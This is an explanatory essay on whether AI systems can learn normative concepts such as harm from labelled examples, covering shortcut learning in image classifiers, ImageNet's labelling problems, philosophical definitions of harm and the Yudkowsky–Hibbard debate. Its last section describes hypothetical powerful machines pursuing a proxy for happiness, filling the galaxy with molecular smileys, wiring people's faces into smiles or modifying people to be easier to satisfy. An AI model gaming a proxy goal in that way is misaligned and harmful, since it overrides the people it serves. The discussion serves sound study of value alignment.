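# How AI systems could learn abstract normative concepts such as harm from data

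## How labelled examples teach a machine a visual category

Using a normative concept, such as harm or fairness, implies a judgement of how things should or should not be. A chatbot that answers medical questions and a robot that works beside people both need some way to tell harmful outcomes from harmless ones. Harm takes so many forms that it is hard to spell out as a set of rules. The obvious alternative is to let a machine learn the concept from data, as machines have learned to recognise cats, cars and faces. The method works for cats, but how far the comparison with harm holds depends on what labelled examples teach and what they leave out.

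### Training a cat classifier

Supervised learning means training a model on examples that people have paired with the right answers, called labels. The people who supply the labels are called annotators. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give a plain account of the procedure in a review for *Nature*.

ImageNet, the dataset behind much of the progress in computer vision during the 2010s, grew to 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers built it. They took the concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms, and searched for each one on image search engines in several languages. Only about a tenth of the results showed the right thing, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort them. A worker saw one concept, such as "Burmese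 cat", with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on every picture that contained one. A picture entered the dataset once enough workers agreed that it showed the concept.

For a computer, a photograph is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255 that record the strength of red, green and blue at each point. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture for students of computer vision, gives the example of a cat picture measuring 800 by 600 points, which takes 1.44 million numbers, none of which corresponds to a whisker. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf, may differ at almost every point if the dog has moved, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may differ at very few. To tell the two animals apart, a classifier has to detect these small differences despite the larger ones between photographs of the same animal.

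A neural network turns the numbers into a score for each category. Its output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers; a typical system of 2015 had hundreds of millions of them. Before training the weights are arbitrary, and a cat may well get its highest score as a truck. An error function then measures how far the scores lie from the right ones. For a single score a simple choice is

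E = ½(y − t)²

where y is the score and t the target. If a photograph of a cat gets a cat score of 0.2 and the target is 1, the error is 0.32. The training program next works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. Suppose one weight multiplies an input of 0.5 when the network computes the cat score. The slope for that weight is (0.2 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.4, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight grows by 0.04, which alone raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22. The program repeats the calculation on a few pictures at a time until the average error stops falling. During training, the network's early layers come to respond to edges and its later layers to parts of objects, although nobody programmed them to.

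Developers then test the network on pictures it was not trained on, since it could score perfectly on its training pictures by memorizing them. The method succeeded by this measure years ago. *Excavating AI*, a critical essay on image datasets by Crawford and Paglen, reports that accuracy in ImageNet's annual contest, which used 1,000 of the dataset's categories, had risen from 71.8% to 97.3% by 2017.

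### What the labels leave open

A label identifies a picture as showing a cat without specifying which features make it so, and many rules fit the same labels. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the same examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace this tendency to the design of the network, the training data, the error function and the method of adjusting the weights.

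A well-known 2018 experiment showed that image classifiers can rely more on texture than on shape, though its interpretation has since changed. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and fur appear together, so a network can label the cat correctly using either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional neural network (CNN, the dominant type of image classifier at the time), chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This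 network chose the shape 81% of the time.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the design of the 2018 test favoured its result. The elephant skin filled the background as well as the cat, and the human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes. Their own test removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%. The older networks were therefore strongly biased towards local shape rather than texture, and better training removes much of that bias.

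An inductive bias may do no damage as long as new pictures resemble the old ones, but it can cause errors under distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is later used on. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. Much smaller changes can also cause errors. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the animals at camera sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites. The new sites were in the same region and had a similar mix of species, but differed mainly in scenery and light.

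Larger models still have this problem. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report in *WildIng* that CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, correctly identified 84.77% of African wildlife photographs but only 16.17% of American ones after further training on photographs from Africa. The two collections differ partly in species as well as scenery, so the drop overstates the effect of a new background alone.

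One common reason for such failures is that the network has learned a proxy, a feature that accompanies the intended concept in the training data but is not the concept. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly. Beery and her co-authors tested a commercial labeller on a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

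A test set drawn from the same source as the training pictures cannot reveal that a model has learned a proxy, because the proxy works there too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia among that hospital's patients to make its predictions.

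### Why labelling works for cats

Despite all this, machines do learn from labelled photographs to recognise cats well enough for everyday use. Four conditions make that possible.

1. The evidence is in the picture. Nobody needs to know what happened before or after the photograph, or what anyone in it was thinking.
2. Annotators agree. Workers who have never met, paid by the task, click on the same pictures.
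3. The label does not change with context. A cat is a cat on a sofa or on a beach, and in any country. *Dive into Deep Learning* builds this into its cartoon example: the pictures change, while the rule that leads from picture to label stays the same.
4. Mistakes are easy to spot. Anyone can see that the labeller missed the cow on the beach, and developers can then add beach pictures to the training data.

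The last of these conditions is important because it lets developers correct the errors that proxies cause. A layperson can't tell when an X-ray has been misread, and the network's reliance on the hospital token was discovered only because somebody tested it elsewhere and investigated why it failed. When mistakes are hard to see, a proxy can stay in use for a long time. Whether labels could teach a machine to recognise harm as they teach it to recognise cats depends on how many of the four conditions also hold for harm.

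### Labels that a picture cannot support

Labelling can fail even within computer vision. In *Abu Ghraib and Witches*, Ahmed-Rengers describes testing Google's Cloud Vision, a service that labels images and estimates how likely they are to contain violence. One image was the 2004 photograph of a detainee at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq then under American control. He stands hooded on a box with electrical wires attached to his fingers. The service labelled the photograph "witch hat" and "costume accessory", and rated violence as unlikely. It also failed to recognise violence in other pictures that Ahmed-Rengers submitted, including images of war crimes and riots.

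Ahmed-Rengers admits that these were informal trials of one product, and they are weak evidence of what later systems can do. The argument built on them holds up better. Whether an act is violent depends on its setting. A kick may be violence in a classroom but part of the game on a football pitch, and a person who smashes a window may be a vandal or a rescuer. It also depends on people's intentions and the power one person holds over another. Ahmed-Rengers concludes that more training data would not solve the problem.

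That conclusion is too strong for the Abu Ghraib photograph itself. The picture is famous, and a network trained on enough copies labelled "torture" would learn to give that answer. But it would have learned to recognise the photograph rather than torture. A harder case in the same essay is a picture of someone picking cotton on a plantation. The worker may be enslaved or free, and the picture may contain no shackles or other sign of which. If two pictures look alike but call for different labels, no number of labelled pictures can teach a network to tell them apart, because the evidence it needs is not in the pictures.

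Yang and colleagues examined the 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet dataset. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 as unsafe, either because the word was offensive in itself or because it could offend when misapplied, as with labels for religion or sexual orientation. Online workers then rated how easy it was to form a mental image of each of the remaining 1,239, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Only 158 averaged 4 or higher, the minimum the researchers recommended for training.

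Some categories, such as "philanthropist", are hard to learn from pictures because a person's face and clothes don't show whether they have donated money. These categories still end up with pictures, partly because search engines return the most distinctive images they have. A search for "Bahamian" returns people in traditional costume, although most Bahamians on most days can't be told from anyone else by their clothes. Annotators also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. They can therefore agree on a label for which the picture offers no good evidence, which makes their agreement less reliable than it seems.

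Yang and colleagues also trained a network on 143 of the categories. Accuracy was higher on the categories that people found easy to picture, 63.8% against 53.0%, but this pattern did not always hold. "Conversational partner" was rated hard to picture and, as one might expect, had an accuracy of only 20.5%. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, also had a low rating, yet the network got 89% of its pictures right. Many of those pictures showed ancient artefacts, and some contained no person at all. Annotators had accepted them, and the network learned to pick out unusual objects with distinctive colours. The test pictures contained the same mistake, so the accuracy figure did not reveal it.

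ImageNet (2021) later announced the removal of 2,702 categories of people from the full dataset. The 1,000 categories used in the annual contest did not change, and only three of them are categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The contest's high scores therefore come almost entirely from animals, plants and objects, for which the four conditions mostly hold.

### Descriptive and normative concepts

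"Philanthropist" and "Bahamian" are hard to see in a photograph, but both are descriptive concepts because they state how things are, and further facts, such as bank records or a passport, can settle whether they apply. Crawford and Paglen found that ImageNet also had judgmental categories, including "Bad Person", "Hypocrite" and "Loser", and that a photograph of a child in sunglasses was filed under a heading that included "failure" and "loser". They write that nouns range "from the descriptive to the judgmental", and ImageNet used them all in the same way.

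Seeing more of the scene would not settle whether the label "loser" fits. Two people could know everything about someone's life and still disagree, because calling someone a loser also judges how a life ought to go. That makes the concept normative. While an annotator who chooses "cat" reports something about the animal, choosing "loser" combines a report about the person in the picture with the annotator's own standard, which other annotators may not share. The students who flagged ImageNet's categories also applied their own standards, since "offensive" is itself a normative concept. Yang and colleagues call offensiveness subjective and constantly evolving, and they planned to let users of the website report further categories.

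Current AI models seldom learn a concept from labels alone. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights, much as in the cat classifier. The text supplies the right answers, so this stage needs no annotators. Post-training is later training that shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Developers may train it on sample answers that people have written, or on people's ratings of its own answers, and a label such as "harmful" usually enters at this point. By then the model has already trained on a vast quantity of writing about injuries, insults, quarrels and apologies, whereas the cat classifier began with arbitrary weights. Computer vision has also moved towards pretraining.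 In 2015 LeCun and colleagues wrote that an early form of it helped only where data sets were small, but wildlife researchers now routinely start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP and adapt it. Santamaria and colleagues note that CLIP tends to generalise less well after such further training and to depend more on accidental correlations.

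## What counts as harm

Developers need correctly labeled photographs to test whether a machine has learned what a cat is. Testing whether it has learned what harm is requires correct answers about harm, and philosophers still disagree about how to define it. Philosophers test a proposed definition much as developers test a classifier, by applying it to cases where the answer seems obvious and looking for mistakes.

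In *What is Harming?*, Gardner divides a theory of harm into its currency and its measure, terms taken from the philosopher Victor Tadros. The currency is what a harmful event damages, such as a person's interests or well-being (how well things go for that person). The measure is the comparison or causal link that ties the damage to the event. Physical harm damages a person's body or health. Emotional harm, which many sources call psychological harm, damages a person's mental state or well-being. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, treat punching and humiliating someone as two ways of adversely affecting that person's well-being.

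When Smith breaks Jones's knees with a baseball bat, all the main theories can agree that Smith harms Jones. They come apart over cases like these:

1. Preemption. A killer shoots a man moments before a second killer would have shot him.
2. The bystander. A passer-by could pull a stranger clear of a falling shelf but does nothing, and the shelf breaks the stranger's leg.
3. The withheld gift. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have enjoyed them, and then keeps them for himself.
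4. The surgeon's cut. A surgeon cuts a patient open in a painful operation that saves the patient's life.
5. The larger benefit. An operation breaks a healthy patient's arm without consent and gives the patient some great advantage. The example is Seana Shiffrin's, and Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, discusses it.

### Setbacks to interests

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, wanted a definition of harm that the criminal law could use. John Stuart Mill had argued that the state may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, so on his view the definition limits when the state may use force. Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), Gardner reports, counts a setback to a person's interest as a harm only if it also wrongs that person. An interest is something in which the person has a stake, such as health or money. By this definition, Batman does not harm Robin, because Robin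 had no claim to the clubs, and the surgeon does not harm the patient if the patient agreed to the operation.

A definition of harm that requires a wrong is too narrow for everyday use. Someone who kills an attacker in justified self-defence wrongs nobody, but the attacker is still harmed. Feinberg himself accepted that earthquakes and plagues cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, although only people can "invade" an interest in the legal sense.

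Other philosophers don't count trivial losses as harms. John Kleinig holds that a newspaper boy who short-changes a millionaire does him no harm, and Shiffrin holds that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars isn't harmed either. These verdicts fit the idea that there is always a strong moral reason not to cause harm. Gardner answers that the reason grows with the size of the harm, so the reason not to cause a tiny harm can be weak. On her view, something is a harm if and only if it impedes a person's well-being. This definition ties harm to well-being, but an impediment or a setback implies a comparison with some other condition, and the definition doesn't specify which.

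### Worse off than one would have been

The most widely discussed answer is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. This explains why even a painless killing normally harms the victim, who loses the good years that would have followed.

Preemption is a serious problem for the counterfactual account of harm, which compares a person's well-being after an act with what it would otherwise have been. Johansson and Risberg imagine that the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and that he would otherwise have sprayed both. Suppose that Batman's well-being is 10 if the Joker leaves him alone, 6 with gas in one eye and 2 with gas in both. On this account, the Joker does not harm Batman, because 6 is better than 2. The 10 is irrelevant because the Joker was not going to leave him alone. Similarly, if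 someone kills a person whom a second killer was ready to shoot, the account implies that the first killer did no harm.

Defenders of the account often distinguish harm overall from harm in some respect. The operation leaves the surgeon's patient better off overall but worse off with respect to pain. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, also uses this distinction to answer preemption cases. It does not seem to help with the tear gas case, because the alternative was gas in both eyes, which, as Johansson and Risberg point out, would not have been better for Batman in any way.

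The withheld gift raises the opposite problem, because the account counts it as a harm and many people do not. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone does not harm them. Hanna replies that the account does not make every failure to benefit a harm. If Batman decides against giving Robin the Batmobile, Robin may be no worse off, because without that decision Batman might never have thought of giving it to him. The golf clubs are different because Batman was going to give them to Robin until the Joker talked him out of it. Hanna argues that if the Joker harmed Robin by depriving him of the clubs, then Batman's change of mind harmed him too, because it had the same effect.

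Preventing a benefit can certainly be harmful. In another of Hanna's examples, a thief steals medicine on its way to a patient, who dies without it. It is less clear whether the loss of some golf clubs is also a harm, and Johansson and Risberg suggest suspending judgement. Hanna allows that a sceptic could keep the account and add a minimum size for harms, though withholding a large enough gift would still count as a harm.

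Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, trace the disagreement to what the person could expect. They replace the golf clubs with a tip that Batman decides not to leave. It sounds right to say he harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The action and its effect on the waiter's income are the same in both places. The paper's formal definition therefore includes a default level of well-being, which anyone applying the definition has to choose.

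### Worse off than before

The temporal account avoids both problems by saying that an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than before. Batman could see out of both eyes until the Joker arrived, so the Joker harms him regardless of what else might have happened. Robin has as many golf clubs as he had yesterday, so Batman's change of mind doesn't harm him.

The account of harm as making someone worse off than before fails when somebody prevents a recovery. Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who gives her recovering son a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. Without the drug, he would have recovered. She has obviously harmed him, although he is no worse off than before. Death is also a problem for the account, because if the dead have no level of well-being, a murder victim has no later level to compare with the earlier one.

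Rabenberg keeps the comparison with the past but adds that preventing a benefit also harms people if it keeps them badly off in the respect concerned. Turning up the heating so that a man's cold lasts another day harms him, but turning it up so that a pill fails to make a healthy man into a bodybuilder does not. This addition gives sensible results for the sick boy and Robin. The drawbacks are that harm now has two separate conditions and someone has to decide where "badly off" begins.

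### Bad states and what causes them

In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman (2009) does not use comparisons of this kind. She holds that causing someone "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death" is enough to harm them. More generally, an action harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, and she is willing to define a bad state as one worse in some way than the normal healthy state for the species.

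Harman's reason is the non-identity problem, a puzzle about future people. In one example, a woman has a temporary condition, and any child she conceives now will be blind. If she waits three months, she will have a different, sighted child. The blind child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so it is not worse off than it would have been. Harman can still say that the woman harmed the child, because she caused its blindness.

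Harman accepts that the surgeon harms the patient. The harm is permissible because it prevents a greater one, and calling it harm explains why doctors treat surgery as a last resort. The operation on the healthy patient prevents no greater harm, and Harman holds that a benefit can outweigh a harm without justifying it.

Her approach has difficulty with people who lose a great deal but remain well off. A brain injury that reduces a genius to average intelligence surely harms her, yet average intelligence is not a bad state. Her approach also has difficulty with imperfect help. Rabenberg imagines a wizard who gives a new arm to someone whose arm was torn off. The new arm aches and often goes numb, so the wizard has put that person in a bad state, but nobody would say he has harmed them.

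On Gardner's causal account, an event harms a person if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm. A state is a harm if the person would have had more of something good or less of something bad without it. To make this comparison, one imagines the person without the state, even if the event that caused it still happened. In the case of Jones's broken knees, one imagines Jones with sound knees, so it does not matter that Brown was waiting to break them with another bat.

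Johansson and Risberg argue against a simple version of this idea. In their example, a hundred fans queue to cure Batman of a disease, and only one may give him a pill. The first fan gives him a pill, and he recovers. The last fan's pill would have worked just as well, and its strawberry taste would have left him slightly happier. The nearest alternative to Batman's being in exactly his present condition is that he got the strawberry pill. The account therefore implies that the first fan harmed him by curing him.

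The table applies each definition to the five cases.

| Harm as | Preemption | Bystander | Withheld gift | Surgeon's cut | Larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongful setback to an interest (Feinberg) | Depends on how one measures a setback | Only if he had a duty to help | No | No, given consent | Yes, if the arm counts separately from the gain |
| Being worse off than otherwise | No | Yes, if he would otherwise have helped | Yes, if Batman would otherwise have given the clubs | In one respect only | In one respect only |
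| Being worse off than before | Yes, if death can make someone worse off | Yes, if inaction can be a cause | No | In one respect only | In one respect only |
| Being put in a bad state (Harman) | Yes | Yes, if inaction can be a cause | No | Yes, but permissible | Yes, and the benefit alone does not justify it |
| Being caused a harmful state (Gardner) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Robin's missing enjoyment is such a state | Yes, along with a benefit | Yes, along with a benefit |

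Harman's account handles these five cases well but has trouble with the genius and the wizard. All five definitions can give the same answer about Jones's knees. A set of only such clear cases would fit every definition in the table, just as ordinary photographs of cats fit both a rule about shape and a rule about texture.

### Bradley's case for giving up the notion

Bradley concluded in 2012 that moral philosophy should stop using the concept of harm. Rabenberg lists seven tests that Bradley set for a theory of harm. The theory must fit the clear cases and allow for different sorts of beings. It must not assume that harming is wrong, or that any particular theory of well-being is true. It must explain what all harms have in common, not just list them accurately. It must also show why people have reason to avoid harm to themselves and why moral rules against harming others make sense.

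Bradley found that none of the existing accounts of harm met his criteria. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. He also suspected that judgements about harm are unreliable because people are more likely to call an act harmful when they already think it is wrong.

Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of the known definitions does not prove that the concept of harm lacks unity. Murder takes many forms, from poisoning to pushing someone out of an aeroplane, but it is still a single useful concept. If moral disapproval distorts some judgements about harm, that helps a philosopher who wants a tidy definition, because the distorted judgements no longer count against it. They propose that to harm someone is to affect that person's well-being adversely. This definition gets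 the hard cases right largely because readers already have a sense of what "adversely affect" means. They concede that it is less informative than its rivals, and a programmer could not compute anything from it.

Beckers and colleagues think that the philosophers lacked a precise theory of causation. In one of Bradley's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him that would have killed him anyway. Formal definitions of causation can handle this case because they let us hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. This approach is a real advance on such cases of preemption, but it leaves the default level of well-being to human judgement. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people may choose different defaults and so disagree about, for instance, whether a doctor who ends the life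 of a patient in great pain does harm.

Another sceptic, Alastair Norcross, thinks that whether an act harms depends on the conversation, because people compare the act with different alternatives in different conversations. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends calling some acts harmful outright. Johansson and Risberg add that "harmful" does not work like "tall". A 190-centimetre man is tall among his colleagues and short among basketball players, but a mosquito bite is still harmful even when people are discussing deaths.

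Philosophers keep proposing new accounts of harm. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, revises the counterfactual account to give special weight to the alternatives that matter to the choice at hand. Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024), in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, examine a theory based on what explains why a person misses out on something, and argue that it faces a dilemma of its own. Bradley may be right that no neat definition exists, but his advice was meant for moral theory, and lawmakers have not followed it. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposal for its AI Act.

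### Harm and its neighbours

Harm often accompanies wrongdoing, but either can occur alone. Bradley observes that a boulder that falls on a hiker by itself harms her exactly as much as one that somebody pushes, though only the person who pushes it is blameworthy. Gardner argues that someone who scratches a stranger's car door wrongs the owner without harming them if nobody ever discovers the scratch.

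Whether offence counts as harm depends on how harm is defined. If harm is any loss of well-being, someone distressed by an insult has suffered some harm. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* notes that on standard utilitarian views, even a religious believer who takes offence at what others do in private is harmed. On Feinberg's definition, the believer is not harmed as long as the private conduct wrongs nobody. Gardner accepts that speech can be harmful but treats whether the state should restrict it as a separate question.

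Risk is the chance of harm. A drunk driver who gets home without an accident has endangered everyone on the road but may have left them no worse off. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021) cites the view that a person who imposes a risk may owe compensation even if no harm follows.

AI developers use "harmful content" for material that they do not want their models to produce, such as bomb-making instructions, harassment or encouragement of suicide. The phrase covers risk and offence as well as harm itself. Bomb-making instructions create a risk of harm, an insult can hurt as soon as somebody reads it, and a crude joke may merely offend. The category can also miss dangerous material. A polite answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine does not look like harmful content, but a patient who follows it could die.

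### Whether harm is a thick concept

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" describes someone as causing suffering willingly or with indifference, and condemns them for it. "Poison" describes what a substance does to a living body and marks the effect as bad for that body. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate things but describe little about them.

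There is a good case that harm is a thick concept. Saying that the shelf harmed the stranger both reports that it changed something about him and judges the change bad for him. Every definition in the table contains a word that expresses this judgement, such as "setback", "worse" or "bad". Replacing that word with a description would require settling what makes a life go well, which Bradley's tests require a definition of harm to leave open. For example, defining well-being as pleasure minus pain would make "worse off" depend only on how much of each a person feels, and harm would become a descriptive concept like temperature.

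Calling an act harmful is still a weaker judgement than calling it cruel. It means the act was bad for the victim but does not by itself condemn whoever caused the harm, so a surgeon can admit to harming a patient and deny having done anything wrong. Feinberg's legal sense of "harm" includes that condemnation. People seem to use the word both ways in everyday speech, and Hanna agrees with Bradley that people's moral judgement of an act tends to determine whether they call it harmful.

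### Who can suffer harm

None of the definitions specifies whose well-being counts. In the introduction to the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018), the host points out that a vegetarian and an omnivore can both honestly say they do not want to harm animals. She suggests they define "harm" differently.

An omnivore and a vegetarian may define harm differently, but they could also share a definition and disagree about something else. Suppose both accept that an event harms a cow if she would have been better off without it. The omnivore may believe that only suffering makes an animal worse off, so painless slaughter doesn't harm the cow, while the vegetarian believes that losing years of grazing also makes her worse off. Or both may agree that slaughter harms the cow, but the omnivore thinks the harm is justified.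 They may also disagree about whether a shopper who buys one steak harms any animal, given that the farm would have raised and killed just as many without that purchase. Gardner discusses this last problem and thinks the answer depends on the correct theory of causation.

Some definitions limit which beings can be harmed. Shiffrin defines harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will, but Rabenberg doubts that mice have wills and is sure that they can suffer harm. Harman's standard of normal health for the species easily covers mice, and perhaps oak trees. Gardner notes that if a loss of well-being must be experienced, nothing that happens after a person's death can harm that person, but if it need not be, slander of the dead might harm them.

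### Lists of harms

One way to avoid having to define harm is to list its kinds. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) names more than 66 in eleven categories. Six categories cover harms to individual people, such as bodily injury, damage to mental health, identity theft and job loss. The other five cover harms to the wider world, including ecosystems, infrastructure, companies and political institutions.

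A second list sets out who or what can suffer harm: living and dead individuals, groups, organisations, animals, plants, natural systems, built systems such as software, and shared creations such as languages and democratic norms. Most philosophical accounts would exclude many of the later entries, since a language, for example, has no well-being. Khan and Prithula also rate each category of harm by how long the damage usually lasts and how far people can undo it. They rate environmental harm as the hardest to reverse and financial harm as the easiest.

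The taxonomy is useful as a checklist. A university that wants to grade essays with software would normally check the software for bias and data security. Khan and Prithula argue that going through the list would also draw attention to students' loss of control over decisions about them and to the stress of grades that nobody can explain. They report that the list covers every harm in a collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents.

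Its own definition of harm, however, is "any adverse effect or damage" to individuals, groups, systems or environments. This relies on "adverse" in the same way that the philosophers' definitions rely on "worse" and "bad", and it gives no baseline for judging whether an effect is adverse. The entries also mix harms with risks, such as "exposure to cyberattack", and with wrongs, such as business ethics violations. Political oppression is listed both as a harm to individuals and as a harm to society.

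A list of this kind doesn't provide the explanation Bradley demands of what all harms have in common. It names the waiter's loss of income but doesn't determine whether Batman harmed him by leaving no tip. Khan and Prithula designed the lower levels of the taxonomy to grow as new harms emerge, but whoever adds an entry must already be able to tell that it is a harm.

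## Whether a learner can find the pattern that harmful acts share

A machine that learns about harm from labelled cases has to recognize kinds of harm that its examples don't include. A person can do this by drawing on a sense of what makes something bad for somebody, but the machine starts without that sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that labels alone cannot supply it. He wrote about happiness and goodness, but the argument applies equally to harm.

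### The argument from *Magical Categories*

Broken into steps, the case made by Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, runs as follows.

1. A picture carries no mark that makes it a positive example. It is positive only relative to a concept that the labeller has in mind.
2. Any realistic set of labels fits an enormous number of concepts, which differ over pictures the learner has not seen.
3. The learner's inductive bias therefore determines which concept it learns, and that bias may not match what the labeller meant.
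4. A mismatch can stay hidden while new cases resemble the training cases. A very powerful machine will meet cases that don't.
5. If people hold a concept for the sake of their values, the right answer in a new kind of case can depend on considerations that played no part in the original labelling.

Yudkowsky concludes that no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good".

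The claim about the number of concepts follows from arithmetic. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 points has 65,536 points, each either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept here is any way of sorting all those pictures into two groups. Each picture can go into either group, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

If the pictures had only two by two points, there would be 16 of them and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them into two groups. Each label rules out half of the remaining sortings, so ten labels leave 64. For each of the six unlabeled pictures, half of those 64 sortings put it in one group and half in the other, so a learner that treated all sortings as equally likely would have learned nothing about those six. It would need all 16 labels, and for the larger pictures it would need all 2^65,536. Any learner that succeeds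 with fewer labels does so because of its inductive bias.

Yudkowsky retells an old story about the US Army to show how a mismatch can stay hidden. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank pictures all came from cloudy days and the forest pictures from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source and admits the story may be untrue. The wildlife camera and hospital X-ray examples are better evidence for the same point.

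### Smiling faces

The essay answered Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard rejected fixed laws for intelligent machines because laws are ambiguous and people need judgement to apply them. He wanted machines to love people as a mother loves her children. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines, where it would reward or discourage behaviour.

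Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Suppose its training data consist of smiles labelled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. Years later, when the machine is far more intelligent than its makers, it comes across a smiley face built from a few molecules. The training labels are consistent both with counting this as a smile and with excluding it.

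Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction that even a simple neural network can learn.

*Magical Categories* replies that telling two things apart is easier than classifying them. A computer can tell that two pictures differ by comparing them point by point, but whether both are smiles depends on what the classifier is for. Someone sorting works of art would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is a painting.

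Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, because a machine could detect that a molecular smiley is unusual and still classify it as a smile. Hibbard is right, however, that this particular mistake is easy to correct, since a developer who has thought of molecular smileys can label a few of them as negative. The difficult cases are the ones that nobody thinks of in time to label.

In *Re*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) had already withdrawn the part of his plan that fixed the machine's recognition of emotions in advance. He now wanted it to keep learning as people changed. He also challenged Yudkowsky to argue against a more capable machine, such as one that recognises people's emotions as accurately as any human and models what makes each person happy in the long run.

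Better recognition would not have answered Yudkowsky's other objection, that a smile is only a proxy for happiness. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire their faces into a permanent smile. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later acknowledged a similar problem, that a machine rewarded for people's satisfaction would modify them to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley argument mistaken, but called it moot.

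### The missing premise

The number of ways to sort a set of pictures depends only on how many pictures there are, so it is the same for cats, tanks or smiles. If this number were enough to show that a machine couldn't learn what harm is, it would also show that a machine couldn't learn what a cat is, and machines have learned that. They learned it from a tiny fraction of the possible pictures because their inductive bias favours sortings close to the ones people use. Anyone arguing that harm is harder to learn needs to give a reason to think that the same kind of bias will work poorly for harm.

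Yudkowsky's reason is that concepts such as happiness are "unnatural" categories, whose boundaries depend on a complicated set of human values. He gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her life support. A machine could study any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether switching off her life support would be murder. No ancient Greek was in her condition, so nobody labelling those pictures would have had to think about what made her case so hard, and the labels would not reflect it.

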